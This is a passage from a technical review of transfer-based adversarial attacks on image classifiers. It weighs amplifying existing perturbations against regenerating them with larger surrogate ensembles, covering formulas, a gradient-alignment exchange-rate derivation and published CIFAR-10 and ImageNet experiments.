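# Enlarging existing adversarial examples or generating new ones from large model ensembles: computing cost against perturbation size

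## Adversarial examples, transfer and the two ways to strengthen them

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The difference between the changed input and the original is called the perturbation. In the standard illustration, which Zhang and Li (2018) reproduce in their survey *Adversarial Examples*, a neural network labels a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After a change too faint for a person to notice, the network labels it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

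Someone who can inspect a model can compute such a change directly. To attack a model they cannot inspect (the target model), attackers compute the change on a stand-in they can inspect (the surrogate model) and hope it works on both. When it does, researchers say that the adversarial example transfers. Transfer is unreliable. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a research contest, the share of adversarial examples that transfer ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models, the data and other factors.

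An attacker can make an adversarial example more likely to transfer in two ways. Amplification multiplies the existing perturbation by a factor above 1, which takes almost no computation but alters the image more. Regeneration computes a new perturbation against a larger ensemble of surrogate models, which takes more computation but can succeed with a smaller change. Chen and Vorobeychik (2018) weighed the two in *Regularized Ensembles and Transferability in Adversarial Learning*, after experiments on small image classifiers, and suggested amplifying perturbations from small ensembles as a compromise.

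### The input gradient

A classifier turns an image into one score per class (the logits), and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The loss, J(x, y), measures how badly the output for image x fits the true label y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

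To do so the attacker needs the input gradient, ∇J(x, y), which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value changes. Software computes it by backpropagation, running the model forwards once and then backwards once. One such pair of passes, through one model for one image, is called a gradient evaluation and is a convenient unit of computation.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that tiny changes to the inputs can fool a model because their effects add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by εmn, which grows with n even though no input moves by more than ε. Zhang and Li give a toy example with ten inputs and weights of +1 or −1, where changing each input by 0.5 raises the score from −3 to 2 and the probability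 of the class from about 5% to 88%. A photograph has a hundred thousand values or more, so each can move far less for the same effect. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same method to work, and took the success of their very simple attack as support.

### Measuring the size of a perturbation

An attack might add the perturbation δ = (−4, +4, −4, +4) to four grey pixels with values 5, 120, 200 and 250 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The L∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any one pixel, which is 4. Its L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √(16 + 16 + 16 + 16) = 8. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) point out in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* that the L2 norm is ε√N when each of N values changes by ε. L2 norms for images of different sizes are therefore not comparable, so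 some papers divide the L2 norm by √N and report the root mean square deviation, which is 4 for these pixels.

The perturbation budget, also written ε, is the largest perturbation that an experiment or contest allows, measured in a stated norm. An L∞ budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale is common for photographs. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept ε to 16 or less, reasoning that people see such a change as slight noise, if they notice it at all.

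### Computing a perturbation on one model

The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues. It moves every pixel value by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of the gradient:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

This takes one gradient evaluation. An L2 version replaces the sign by the gradient divided by its own L2 norm.

Kurakin and colleagues turned FGSM into an iterative attack (I-FGSM) by taking many small steps of size α and computing a fresh gradient at each:

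xₜ₊₁ = clip_ε(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y))), starting from x₀ = x

Here clip_ε keeps each pixel value within ε of the original and within the range from 0 to 255. With α = 1 and a budget of 16, their rule gives 20 steps, each requiring one gradient evaluation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is essentially the same loop, usually started from a random point inside the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made it the inner step of adversarial training, in which developers train a model on the adversarial examples that PGD finds.

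More steps do not automatically mean better transfer. Dong and colleagues attacked the image classifier Inception v3 with 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, at a budget of 16, and then tried the results on a related network, Inception v4. FGSM fooled the surrogate on 72.3% of images and the target on 28.2%. Ten steps of I-FGSM fooled the surrogate every time but the target on only 22.8%. Their explanation is that the iterations overfit: they follow quirks of the surrogate's loss that the target does not share. Their remedy was to give the gradient a memory, called momentum:

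gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The factor μ sets how much of the earlier gradients is kept, and dividing by the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) keeps one large gradient from dominating the rest. With μ = 1, success on Inception v4 rose to 48.8% with the same ten gradient evaluations. The number of gradient evaluations is therefore a fair basis for comparing attacks only when the method stays the same.

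FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks: they raise the surrogate's loss as far as they can within ε. A minimum-norm attack instead computes the smallest perturbation that changes the surrogate's label. The best-known example is DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015). For a model with two classes and a score f whose sign decides between them, DeepFool treats f as linear around the current point and steps straight to the place where the linear version reaches zero:

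rᵢ = −f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂²

DeepFool repeats this step until the label changes, and the perturbation is the sum of the steps. With more than two classes, it calculates the distance to the boundary of each rival class and steps towards the nearest, which needs a gradient for every class considered. In practice it took fewer than three iterations. On GoogLeNet, the average DeepFool perturbation had an L2 norm equal to 0.19% of the image's norm. The figure for FGSM was 4.7%, with ε just large enough to fool the network on 90% of images, but FGSM ran in a tenth of the time.

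A DeepFool perturbation stops at the surrogate's decision boundary, often exactly on it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the finished perturbation by 1.02 to push the image across. This is already a small amplification, but a target whose boundary lies slightly further out will still classify the image correctly. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses fixed-budget attacks to study transfer. Making the surrogate misclassify an image with high confidence requires a larger change, but the target is then more likely to misclassify it too.

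### Surrogates and ensembles

Online services rarely disclose their models, so an attacker usually cannot compute their gradients. Demontis and colleagues describe how an attacker who cannot query the target either can collect data resembling its training data, train a surrogate on it, attack the surrogate and try the resulting examples on the target. The contest report describes two options for an attacker who can send queries. One is to train a substitute on the target's outputs, which takes a large one-time effort at the outset. The other is to use search methods that query the target directly, which need no surrogate but take much longer for each image.

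The idea of attacking several surrogates together comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They were after targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks the wrong label in advance; an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. With a single surrogate, the chosen label carried over to another model for at most 4% of images. They supposed that an image which fools several models at once is more likely to fool one more, and so averaged the surrogates' probabilities and solved

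minimise over x′: −log(Σₖ wₖ · pₖ(y* | x′)) + λ · d(x, x′)

where pₖ(y* | x′) is the probability that surrogate k assigns to the chosen label y*, the weights wₖ sum to 1, d measures distance from the original and λ sets how much distance counts. (In their experiments they set λ to 0 and controlled the size of the perturbation through the step size.) They used five ImageNet networks, four as surrogates and the fifth as the target, in rotation. The chosen label now carried over for between 11% and 46% of images, depending on which network they held out. These perturbations were also larger, with a root mean square deviation of about 30 against 23, although Liu and colleagues report that enlarging the single-surrogate perturbations had not helped the labels to transfer.

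Dong and colleagues compared three ways of combining the models, which were averaging their logits, their probabilities or their losses. With the momentum attack, three surrogates and Inception v3 held out as the target, the success rates were 87.9%, 83.3% and 81.9% respectively. Averaging the logits also had the highest success rate in their other comparisons. Chen and Vorobeychik add up the surrogates' gradients. Adding the gradients of the losses gives the same direction as averaging the losses with equal weights, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. None of these choices changes the amount of computation much, because each step still needs a forward and a backward pass through every surrogate.

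Dong and colleagues compare generating an adversarial example to training a model. The surrogates correspond to the training data, the adversarial example to the model being trained, and transfer to the model's performance on unseen data. In this analogy, a larger ensemble improves transfer for the same reason that more training data usually helps a model generalize.

### Amplification, regeneration and what each costs

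For a finished perturbation δ and a factor s above 1, amplification is

x′ = clip(x + s · δ)

where clip forces every value back into the range from 0 to 255. Clipping matters more than it might seem. Take the four pixels again, with s = 3. Tripling δ gives (−12, +12, −12, +12), and adding that to (5, 120, 200, 250) gives (−7, 132, 188, 262). Two of these values do not exist in an image. After clipping the pixels are (0, 132, 188, 255), and the change that remains is (−5, +12, −12, +5). Its L2 norm is about 18.4, not 24, so the perturbation has grown 2.3 times instead of 3. The average absolute change has grown only from 4 to 8.5. The L∞ norm, meanwhile, has gone from 4 to 12, exactly as ordered, and anyone who looked only at that figure would miss the loss. Clipping has also turned the perturbation slightly away from its original direction (the cosine between old and new is about 0.92).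 Images with large areas of near-black or near-white lose the most.

Tripling an FGSM perturbation gives the same image as running FGSM with three times the budget, because the sign of the gradient at x does not depend on ε. An iterative attack with a tripled budget would compute new gradients along the way and probably end at a different image. Amplification keeps the direction that the attack found near the original image, but Liu and colleagues observed that the gradient's direction changes a great deal at larger distances. Amplification must also leave the image's meaning intact. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiplied DeepFool perturbations of handwritten digits by up to 3 and noted that the enlarged change can actually turn one digit into another, in which case the model's changed prediction is no longer a mistake.

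Regeneration with K surrogates and T steps takes K × T gradient evaluations per image. The three-surrogate attack just described takes 30 with ten steps, and Dong and colleagues also ran six surrogates for 20 steps, which takes 120. DeepFool multiplies the count by the number of classes it considers, so two steps against eight surrogates with ten classes each would take about 160 backward passes. With 1,000 classes, the count would become unmanageably large. The version in CleverHans, a software library of attacks, lets the user set how many classes to test against, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016).

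The attacker also needs enough memory to hold all K models at once, or extra time to load them in turn. The models may need training too. Liu and colleagues downloaded pretrained networks, but an attacker in a field without public models has to train every surrogate. If training the surrogates takes F units of computation and the attacker uses them on n images, the average computation per image is K × T + F/n. For a handful of images, training could easily account for most of the total.

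Amplification adds no gradient evaluations, only a multiplication, an addition and a clip for each pixel value. An attacker who already has a perturbation from k surrogates saves all K × T gradient evaluations, while one starting from nothing must first run k × T and so saves (K − k) × T. The attacker also has to choose s, and can't check which value is enough without querying the target. The attack fails if s is too low, but setting s higher than needed degrades the image unnecessarily.

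The two methods can be compared at a fixed attack success rate (the share of adversarial examples that fool the target model) of, say, 80%. Various pairs of ensemble size K and amplification factor s may reach that rate, and comparing them shows how much computing is saved for a given increase in perturbation size. In some cases, no amount of amplification may make up for a smaller ensemble, because Zhang and Li describe transfer as rising with perturbation size only within a certain range. Amplification is also impossible when a perturbation already reaches its L∞ limit at every pixel, but a DeepFool perturbation, which stops growing as soon as the surrogate misclassifies the image, may leave considerable room for it.

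## Theory: how far a larger perturbation can replace more models

We can compare an amplification factor with a number of surrogates by measuring how each affects the target's loss. Demontis and colleagues define the transferability of an adversarial example as the target's loss on it. They approximate that loss as linear, assuming that the target's input gradient stays the same however far the image moves. Under that assumption, a short calculation gives the amplification factor that makes up for a smaller ensemble. This factor depends heavily on how similar different models' gradients are.

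### The first-order formula

Let ĝ be the surrogate's input gradient and g the target's, both at the original image. If the surrogate's loss were linear, the best perturbation with an L2 norm of ε would point straight along ĝ. It would change the target's loss by

ΔJ ≈ ε · ‖g‖₂ · R, where R = (ĝ · g) / (‖ĝ‖₂ ‖g‖₂)

R is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. R is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. When R is negative, the perturbation raises the target's confidence in the right label. An attacker with full access to the target would have R = 1, so R is also the fraction of that attacker's effect that a transferred perturbation of the same size achieves.

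If an image has two pixels and the target's gradient is (0.03, 0.04), which has length 0.05, an attacker who knew this gradient would add (6, 8) at ε = 10 and raise the loss by 0.5. An attacker who has only a surrogate with gradient (0.02, 0) would add (10, 0), which raises the target's loss by 0.3, because R is 0.6. Multiplying this perturbation by 1/0.6, to give (16.7, 0), brings the increase up to 0.5. A surrogate with a better-aligned gradient would also do so, without a larger perturbation.

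Amplification changes ε, and a larger ensemble changes R. The remaining factor, ‖g‖₂, is a property of the target model. Demontis and colleagues note that among models trained with the same algorithm, strongly regularised ones (whose training penalises large weights) tend to have smaller input gradients. A target with half the gradient norm needs twice the perturbation with either method, so this factor cancels when the two are compared.

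### An exchange rate

What follows is an original calculation from this formula, not a published result. Suppose that K surrogates and the target all have input gradients of length 1, and that every pair of these gradients has the same cosine, ρ. The average of the surrogates' gradients, ḡ, then satisfies

ḡ · g = ρ and ‖ḡ‖² = (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

Dividing the first by the square root of the second gives the ensemble's alignment with the target:

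R(K) = ρ√K / √(1 + (K − 1)ρ)

For a single surrogate this is just ρ. To match the ensemble, an attacker must multiply a single-surrogate perturbation by

A(K) = R(K) / R(1) = √( K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) )

Starting from k surrogates instead of one, the factor is A(K)/A(k). As K grows, A(K) approaches a ceiling of 1/√ρ.

The ceiling is easier to understand if we split each gradient into a part of length √ρ that all the models share and a part of length √(1 − ρ) that is private to one model and at right angles to everything else. Averaging K gradients leaves the shared part unchanged and shrinks the private part by a factor of √K. With infinitely many surrogates only the shared part remains, and its cosine with the target's gradient is only √ρ because the target's gradient also has a private part, which the surrogates give no information about.

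| Cosine ρ | A(4) | A(8) | A(20) | Ceiling | Enlargement for 4 models to match 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.51 | 1.71 | 1.87 | 2.00 | 1.23 |
| 0.14 | 1.68 | 2.01 | 2.34 | 2.67 | 1.39 |
| 0.006 | 1.98 | 2.77 | 4.24 | 12.9 | 2.14 |

With ρ = 0.25, enlarging a four-model perturbation by 23% matches the effect of using twenty models with a fifth of the gradient evaluations, or 40 instead of 200 for a ten-step attack. This would raise a perturbation budget of 16 to about 20. Going from eight surrogates to sixteen has the same effect as enlarging the perturbation by just under 8%, and thirteen surrogates reach nine-tenths of the ceiling.

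When ρ is only 0.006, the four-model perturbation must more than double to match the larger ensemble, from a budget of 16 to 34, which is well above what experimenters usually allow. Going from eight surrogates to sixteen has the same effect as enlarging the perturbation by 38%, and reaching nine-tenths of the ceiling takes about 700 surrogates. When gradients are nearly at right angles, A(K) is close to √K for any ensemble of practical size, so quadrupling the number of models has about the same effect as doubling the perturbation.

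In the same geometry, the cosine between ḡ and each surrogate's gradient is exactly 1/A(K), so an ensemble attack is weaker on each surrogate by the same factor that it gains on the target. This loss matters for one-step attacks such as FGSM, which Liu and colleagues found in 2016 to be disappointing against an ensemble. They suggested that this was because the ensemble's gradient was almost orthogonal to each member's. That overstates the angle for their four surrogates, since the average of four orthogonal gradients of equal length has a cosine of 0.5 with each, an angle of 60 degrees. With 64 surrogates the cosine would be 0.125, and the explanation would be more convincing.

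*Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) describes an early version of this trade-off from the defender's side. If a defender trains two models to have orthogonal gradients, a small step along one gradient leaves the other model unaffected. An attacker who knows both can still step along the average of the two gradients, but according to the paper this requires twice the perturbation. (Measured by L2 norm, the factor is only √2, or about 1.41.) Only gradients in exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, rule out a single step that fools both models. This defence does not extend beyond two models, because three gradients cannot all be opposite to one another. The lowest cosine that every pair among K gradients can share is −1/(K − 1), which is −0.5 for three models and −0.05 for twenty-one.

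### How similar the gradients of real models are

The measurements for large image classifiers lie near the bottom row of the table. Liu and colleagues (2016) found that the cosines between the input gradients of their five ImageNet networks were all close to 0. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean cosine of 0.0062 among three surrogates and 0.0055 among four, and the value 0.006 above comes from these figures.

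The cosine is higher among models that have more in common. *FlyHack* (2026) compared 50 models of the fly's visual system, all with the same architecture and training objective, and found a mean cosine of 0.14. For ordinary convolutional networks of the same size that differed only in their random starting point, the mean was −0.08. The 0.25 in the table is an assumed value, included to show what closely related models would imply. It is higher than any of these measurements.

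The formula requires the cosine between models' gradients to predict how well attacks transfer. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) found an almost perfect correlation between the two. In its experiments, a defence was placed in various arrangements around LeNet, a small image classifier, and attacks computed on one arrangement were tried on the others. The attacks transferred better when the gradients were more similar, but the correlation covers only a handful of arrangements, all compared with the same one. Demontis and colleagues also found a correlation, across many more pairs of models, in experiments on digits and malware.

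*Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) changed the alignment deliberately, by fine-tuning several versions of VGG-16, a pretrained ImageNet network, so that their gradients differed from the baseline's to varying degrees. Robustness rose with misalignment for every type of attack tested. This is better evidence of cause and effect, though fine-tuning may also have changed other properties, such as the length of the gradients, which the formula counts separately.

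The *FlyHack* results fit the formula less well. At a fixed perturbation bound, attacks transferred between the fly models in 61% of cases and between the same-size convolutional networks in 50%. The convolutional networks had a mean cosine of −0.08, for which the formula predicts that an average attack would slightly help the target, yet half of the attacks succeeded. This convolutional result is weak evidence because it rests on only six ordered pairs of networks and 24 outcomes. When *FlyHack* instead scaled each perturbation to a size specific to its source model, transfer was lower between the fly models (15%) than between the convolutional ones (29%).

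In a linear model, a perturbation whose direction has cosine R with the target's gradient must be 1/R times the shortest distance to reach the decision boundary. On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's nearly shortest perturbations had 0.19% of the image's L2 norm. With ρ = 0.006, a perturbation made from a single surrogate would need to be 167 times as large, or 32% of the image's norm, and one made from twenty surrogates 39 times as large, or 7.5%. FGSM with a budget of 16 changes a uniform mid-grey image by 12.5% of its norm, and in Dong and colleagues' experiment it fooled an unseen network on 28.2% of images. This rough comparison mixes different networks, but it suggests that attacks may transfer despite near-zero cosines because the usual budgets are so much larger than the shortest distance to the boundary.

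### Where the straight line fails

The formula may be inaccurate for budgets that large because it is a first-order approximation. Demontis and colleagues expect it to hold for small perturbations, and for larger ones only if the classifier is linear or has little curvature, as strongly regularised models do.

One measurement by Yang and colleagues suggests that large networks are far from this. They compared an ensemble's average gradient in one iteration with its average gradient in the next, and with three surrogates the mean cosine was 0.0023. In their main experiments, an iteration moves each pixel by at most 1.6 on the 0–255 scale. If this figure is typical, even such a small step leaves the gradient almost unrelated to the previous one. The two are less similar than the gradients they measured for different networks at the same image. A gradient that changes this fast can't reliably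 predict what happens 16 or 34 units away. But cosines measured pixel by pixel may miss coarser structure that the models share.

Decision boundaries show signs of such structure. Liu and colleagues in 2016 plotted how five networks labelled one photograph as it was moved along the gradient of VGG-16 and along a random direction at right angles to it. The regions in which the networks gave the right label matched closely, although the networks' gradients were nearly orthogonal to each other. Moving against the gradient, which at first makes VGG-16 more confident of the right label, also reached the boundary much sooner than moving in the random direction. If this is common beyond the single image they tested, a perturbation with a slightly negative cosine could still fool the target once it is large enough, which might explain the results for the convolutional networks in *FlyHack*.

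Curvature can make amplification work better or worse than the exchange rate implies. Suppose that multiplying a perturbation by s raises the target's loss by s·u + s²·c, where u is the first-order effect and c comes from curvature. Amplification works better than implied if c is positive and worse if c is negative. With u = 1 and c = −0.2, the original perturbation raises the loss by 0.8, and amplification can raise it by at most 1.25, at s = 2.5, after which the loss falls again. No amplification could then match an ensemble with twice the original effect. Real losses can be even less regular. In the same plots, VGG-16 had a small hole inside the region of correct labels, and slightly enlarging a perturbation that ends in such a hole can make it fail on its own surrogate.

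Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, found the same problem inside the network. They studied attacks that change the values computed by a middle layer, and found that multiplying such a change by γ does not multiply the loss by γ, because the later layers are nonlinear. They kept γ between 2 and 10 in their main experiments, and warn that the loss becomes especially hard to guarantee far above 10. In a test with two VGG-19 networks that shared their early layers, enlarging a change without altering its direction raised the loss of both surrogate and target. An earlier method produced a larger change in a slightly different direction, with a cosine of about 0.90 to the original, and it did worse than smaller changes along the original direction. By the linear formula, a cosine of 0.90 reduces the effect by only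 a tenth, which the extra size should easily have offset. Direction therefore seems to matter more than the formula implies, at least in that layer.

Iteration complicates this, because the formula describes a single step from the original image. Li and colleagues ran I-FGSM on ten pairs of VGG-19 networks and tracked the cosine between surrogate and target gradients. After some initial iterations, the two gradients became increasingly different. Li and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which the example soon fools the surrogate more thoroughly than the target, which changes the surrogate's predicted probabilities and hence its gradient, so the next step suits the target less well. Transfer improved markedly when they replaced part of the surrogate's gradient calculation with values from the target (either the probabilities or the record of which internal units were active). Their own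 method, which computes the gradient at a weakened version of the perturbation, kept the two networks better aligned, and its success rate was 4 percentage points above I-FGSM's after 100 iterations. The growing mismatch between gradients gives an attacker choosing between more steps and more models a reason to stop iterating early.

The calculation also used L2 steps, whereas most attacks take the sign of the gradient. This turns out to matter little in theory. For a sign step, the fraction of the full-access effect that survives transfer is 2p − 1, where p is the share of the target's gradient, by absolute value, that lies at pixels where the two gradients have the same sign. If gradient values across pixels follow a joint normal distribution, R(K) and A(K) come out exactly as before. Yang and colleagues' cosines between the signs of the gradients, 0.0061 and 0.0053, are almost the same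 as those between the gradients themselves. (A normal distribution would give about 0.004, so that assumption is not exact.)

Clipping makes amplification less effective than the formula implies. In the earlier four-pixel example, tripling the perturbation multiplied its extent in the original direction by only 2.1. Clipping would have a much smaller effect on most photographs.

### When some models are more alike than others

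Nothing guarantees that the target resembles the surrogates as much as they resemble each other. Let a be the cosine between any two surrogates and b the cosine between each surrogate and the target. The alignment becomes

R(K) = b√K / √(1 + (K − 1)a)

Dividing by R(1) = b cancels b, so the exchange rate depends only on how similar the surrogates are to one another, and an attacker can compute it without querying the target. The absolute size of the perturbation needed still depends on b, which the attacker can't determine without access to the target's gradient. The formula also shows why adding near-identical surrogates helps little. If a is 0.5, adding any number of surrogates helps no more than enlarging the perturbation by a factor of 1.41.

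The exchange rate fails when a new surrogate is closer to the target than the old ones. If one surrogate has a cosine of 0.02 to the target and a second, orthogonal to the first, has a cosine of 0.1, the alignment of their average is 0.12/√2 = 0.085. This is more than four times the original value, whereas A(2) gives a factor of only 1.41. One well-chosen model can therefore improve alignment more than a dozen arbitrary ones, but the attacker may not know which model to choose.

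Success rates alone do not reveal the alignment. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports a comparison in which FGSM examples from four ResNet surrogates fooled another ResNet on 60.2% of images. They fooled MaxViT-T, which has a quite different architecture, on 34.1%, and the much older AlexNet on 77.6%. AlexNet hardly resembles the surrogates more than another ResNet does, so its high rate more likely reflects its own vulnerability, the factor ‖g‖₂.

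An ensemble helps even less when its gradients differ in length. If an attacker adds two orthogonal gradients of lengths 3 and 1, the sum has a cosine of 0.95 with the first and 0.32 with the second. When both are equally similar to the target's gradient, adding the second surrogate raises the cosine with the target's gradient by a factor of 1.26, instead of the 1.41 it would give if the lengths were equal. Demontis and colleagues report that longer gradients tend to come from weakly regularised models, which they also found to be worse surrogates, so adding unscaled gradients gives more weight to the worse surrogates. Scaling the gradients to the same length would avoid this with almost no extra computation.

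### Theorems about growing ensembles

Two more formal results drop the straight line and study what happens to an attack as its ensemble grows. The first is by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, a different group from the 2016 paper's. They consider targeted attacks and imagine a whole population of classifiers. Let x* be the adversarial example with the lowest average loss for the chosen label over the entire population, within the budget, and x̂ the one with the lowest average loss over K surrogates. If the surrogates are independent random draws from the population, and x̂ approaches x* as K grows, then

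- the distance between x̂ and x* shrinks in proportion to 1/√K;
- the excess loss of x̂ over x*, averaged over the population, shrinks in proportion to 1/K.

These rates agree with the geometry of common and private parts. Averaging shrinks the private parts by a factor of √K, and for large K the shortfall of R(K) from its ceiling is about (1 − ρ)/(2ρK) of the ceiling. The size of the shortfall also depends strongly on ρ. At twenty surrogates, it is 7% with ρ = 0.25 but 67% with ρ = 0.006.

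For cross-entropy loss, Liu and colleagues also derive the constant, which gives an excess loss of about D/(2K), where D is the number of values in the image and K is the number of surrogates. Their images have 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, so D is about 150,000. For their largest ensemble, which has 64 surrogates, the formula gives an excess loss of nearly 1,200. By comparison, a classifier that spread its probability evenly over 1,000 classes would have a loss of 6.9. Reducing the excess to 1 would take about 75,000 surrogates, so the formula cannot describe any ensemble that anyone has run.

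The derivation also has weak points. It uses an equality between the spread of the gradients and the curvature of the loss, which statisticians normally prove when the loss is the negative log-probability of the sampled data. Here the samples are models, and cross-entropy is not the log-probability of drawing a model, so it is unclear whether the equality still holds. A normal limit of this form also requires x* to lie inside the perturbation budget, but attacks usually push many pixels to the edge of it.

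Liu and colleagues ask readers to take their theorems as a sign of convergence with no direct relation to the measured results. Their surrogates are public networks pretrained on ImageNet, which are not strictly independent draws. The measured success rate rises with the logarithm of the ensemble size, which the theorems do not predict.

Liu and colleagues also describe a practical obstacle, which they call gradient conflict. As they increased the ensemble from 1 to 30 surrogates, the averaged gradient after ten steps of the momentum attack shrank to zero. They suspect that the gradients of normally trained models point in random directions and cancel out. Random directions alone would not shrink the average to zero, since thirty orthogonal gradients of length 1 have an average of length 0.18. A mean pairwise cosine of −0.034 would bring it to zero. The attack may also have reached an optimum,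 where the surrogates' gradients must sum to zero, as *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* notes in one of its proofs. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem with attacks that increase the agreement between the surrogates' gradients or reduce the variance between them. Plain averaging over a large ensemble may therefore gain less than A(K), while these attacks may gain more.

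The second result comes from Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They define the transferability error of an adversarial example as the gap between its average loss over a population of models and the highest average loss that any example within the same budget could achieve. For squared-error loss they split it exactly:

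transferability error = best achievable loss − vulnerability − diversity

Vulnerability is the loss of the population's average prediction, and diversity is the variance of the individual predictions around that average. To reduce the error, an attacker wants both to be large, but there is a trade-off between them. Suppose the right label is +1 and each model outputs a number between −1 and +1. If an adversarial example makes every model output −1, the vulnerability is (−1 − 1)² = 4 and the diversity is 0. If it makes half the models output −1 and leaves the rest at +1, the average is 0 and vulnerability and diversity are both 1, so their total falls from 4 to 2. The second attack produces more diversity but is weaker, because half the models still give the right answer.

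Yao and colleagues advise attackers to choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse, but their experiments suggest that strength matters far more. They trained 54 small networks on digits, clothing and small photographs, and attacked a larger network with up to 18 of them at once. They measured diversity as the variance of the models' predictions on the finished adversarial example. This variance was about ten times smaller than the loss over the course of an attack, and about a hundred times smaller than the vulnerability when they enlarged the ensemble on the photographs. Low similarity between the surrogates' gradients, which makes additional surrogates useful in A(K), is a different property.

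Their main theorem gives an upper bound on the transferability error. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ 4 · C(K) + √( (18γβ²/K) · ln( 2^(2+1/γ) · H^(1/α) / δ ) )

Here C(K) measures how flexibly the surrogates' losses can fit random patterns. For simple feed-forward networks, it is at most a constant divided by √K, and the constant is smaller when the weights are smaller. β is the largest possible loss, α is any number above 1, and γ = α/(α − 1). H measures how much the surrogates depend on one another and equals 1 when they are independent. Including H is better than assuming independent draws, because networks trained for similar tasks on similar data are not independent. If dependence grows quickly as the attacker adds models, the second term may not shrink. The theorem does not apply to exact copies of one network.

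The bound is numerically very loose, though. The error cannot exceed β, so the bound is informative only when its right-hand side is below β. At 95% confidence, even with perfectly independent surrogates and the most favourable choice of α, the second term alone exceeds β for ensembles with fewer than 92 members, and the largest ensemble Yao and colleagues used had 18. The theorem supports the direction of their advice (more surrogates, less dependence, smaller weights where there is overfitting), but it cannot show how much an extra surrogate helps.

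Neither theorem quantifies the benefit of amplification, because both hold the perturbation budget fixed. In Yao and colleagues' definition, an adversarial example has no transferability error if it is the best possible one within its budget, even if it fools hardly any models. Fooling more models then requires a larger perturbation, because additional surrogates cannot improve the example.

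## A direct comparison at equal perturbation size

Chen and Vorobeychik ran experiments comparing enlarged perturbations with ensemble-generated ones. Their paper is mainly about whether regularising a network, or replacing its top layer with a linear support vector machine (SVM, an older kind of classifier), makes it harder for attacks to transfer. Experiments 6 to 8 concern the attacker's choice of surrogates, and experiment 7 compares perturbations of equal size.

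### Models, attack and measures

The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 pixel colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Chen and Vorobeychik trained all the classifiers on the same data. The classifiers were ResNet-20 models, small networks of twenty layers, and differed mainly in their L1 and L2 regularisation. L1 regularisation adds the absolute values of the weights to the training loss and drives many of them to zero. L2 regularisation adds their squares and mostly shrinks the large ones.

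Chen and Vorobeychik ran the L2 version of DeepFool on the 10,000 test images, summing the surrogates' gradients when there were several. They then measured the success rate (the share of the resulting images that fool a held-out model) and the noise magnitude (the average absolute difference in pixel values between the adversarial example and the original).

In experiment 7, "equal size" means equal noise magnitude. Two perturbations with the same noise magnitude can differ in L2 norm, which DeepFool tries to keep small. For example, changing four pixels by (−4, +4, −4, +4) or by (16, 0, 0, 0) gives a noise magnitude of 4 in both cases, but the L2 norms are 8 and 16.

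### The three experiments

In experiment 6, Chen and Vorobeychik attacked all 255 combinations of eight surrogate models, including each model alone, and tested the resulting adversarial examples on two held-out models. Examples from larger ensembles transferred better, but their perturbations were also larger. DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary, and the combined boundary of several models is usually further away than that of one. The better transfer could therefore have come from the larger perturbations.

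In Experiment 7, Chen and Vorobeychik removed this difference by scaling up the smaller ensembles' perturbations until their noise magnitude matched that of the eight-model ensemble, which was 2.37, or just under 1% of the range from 0 to 255. The larger ensembles' perturbations still transferred better, so adding surrogates had evidently improved the perturbation's direction as well as increasing its size. The paper plots the success rates but doesn't tabulate them, so it is clearer that the larger ensembles did better than by how much.

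Experiment 8 used up to 18 surrogates, and success kept rising, but more slowly. The text describes these surrogates as ResNet-20 models, but the figure caption calls them ResNet-SVM, the version with the replaced top layer. The discrepancy matters little for the general shape of the curve, but it would matter to anyone combining the results of experiments 7 and 8.

All three experiments contain fewer independent observations than the number of ensembles suggests. There are 70 ways to choose four surrogates from eight, but two such ensembles share about two members on average. Only one ensemble contains all eight, so the largest ensemble in experiment 7 is a single case, tested on two models.

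### The hypothesis about cancelling features

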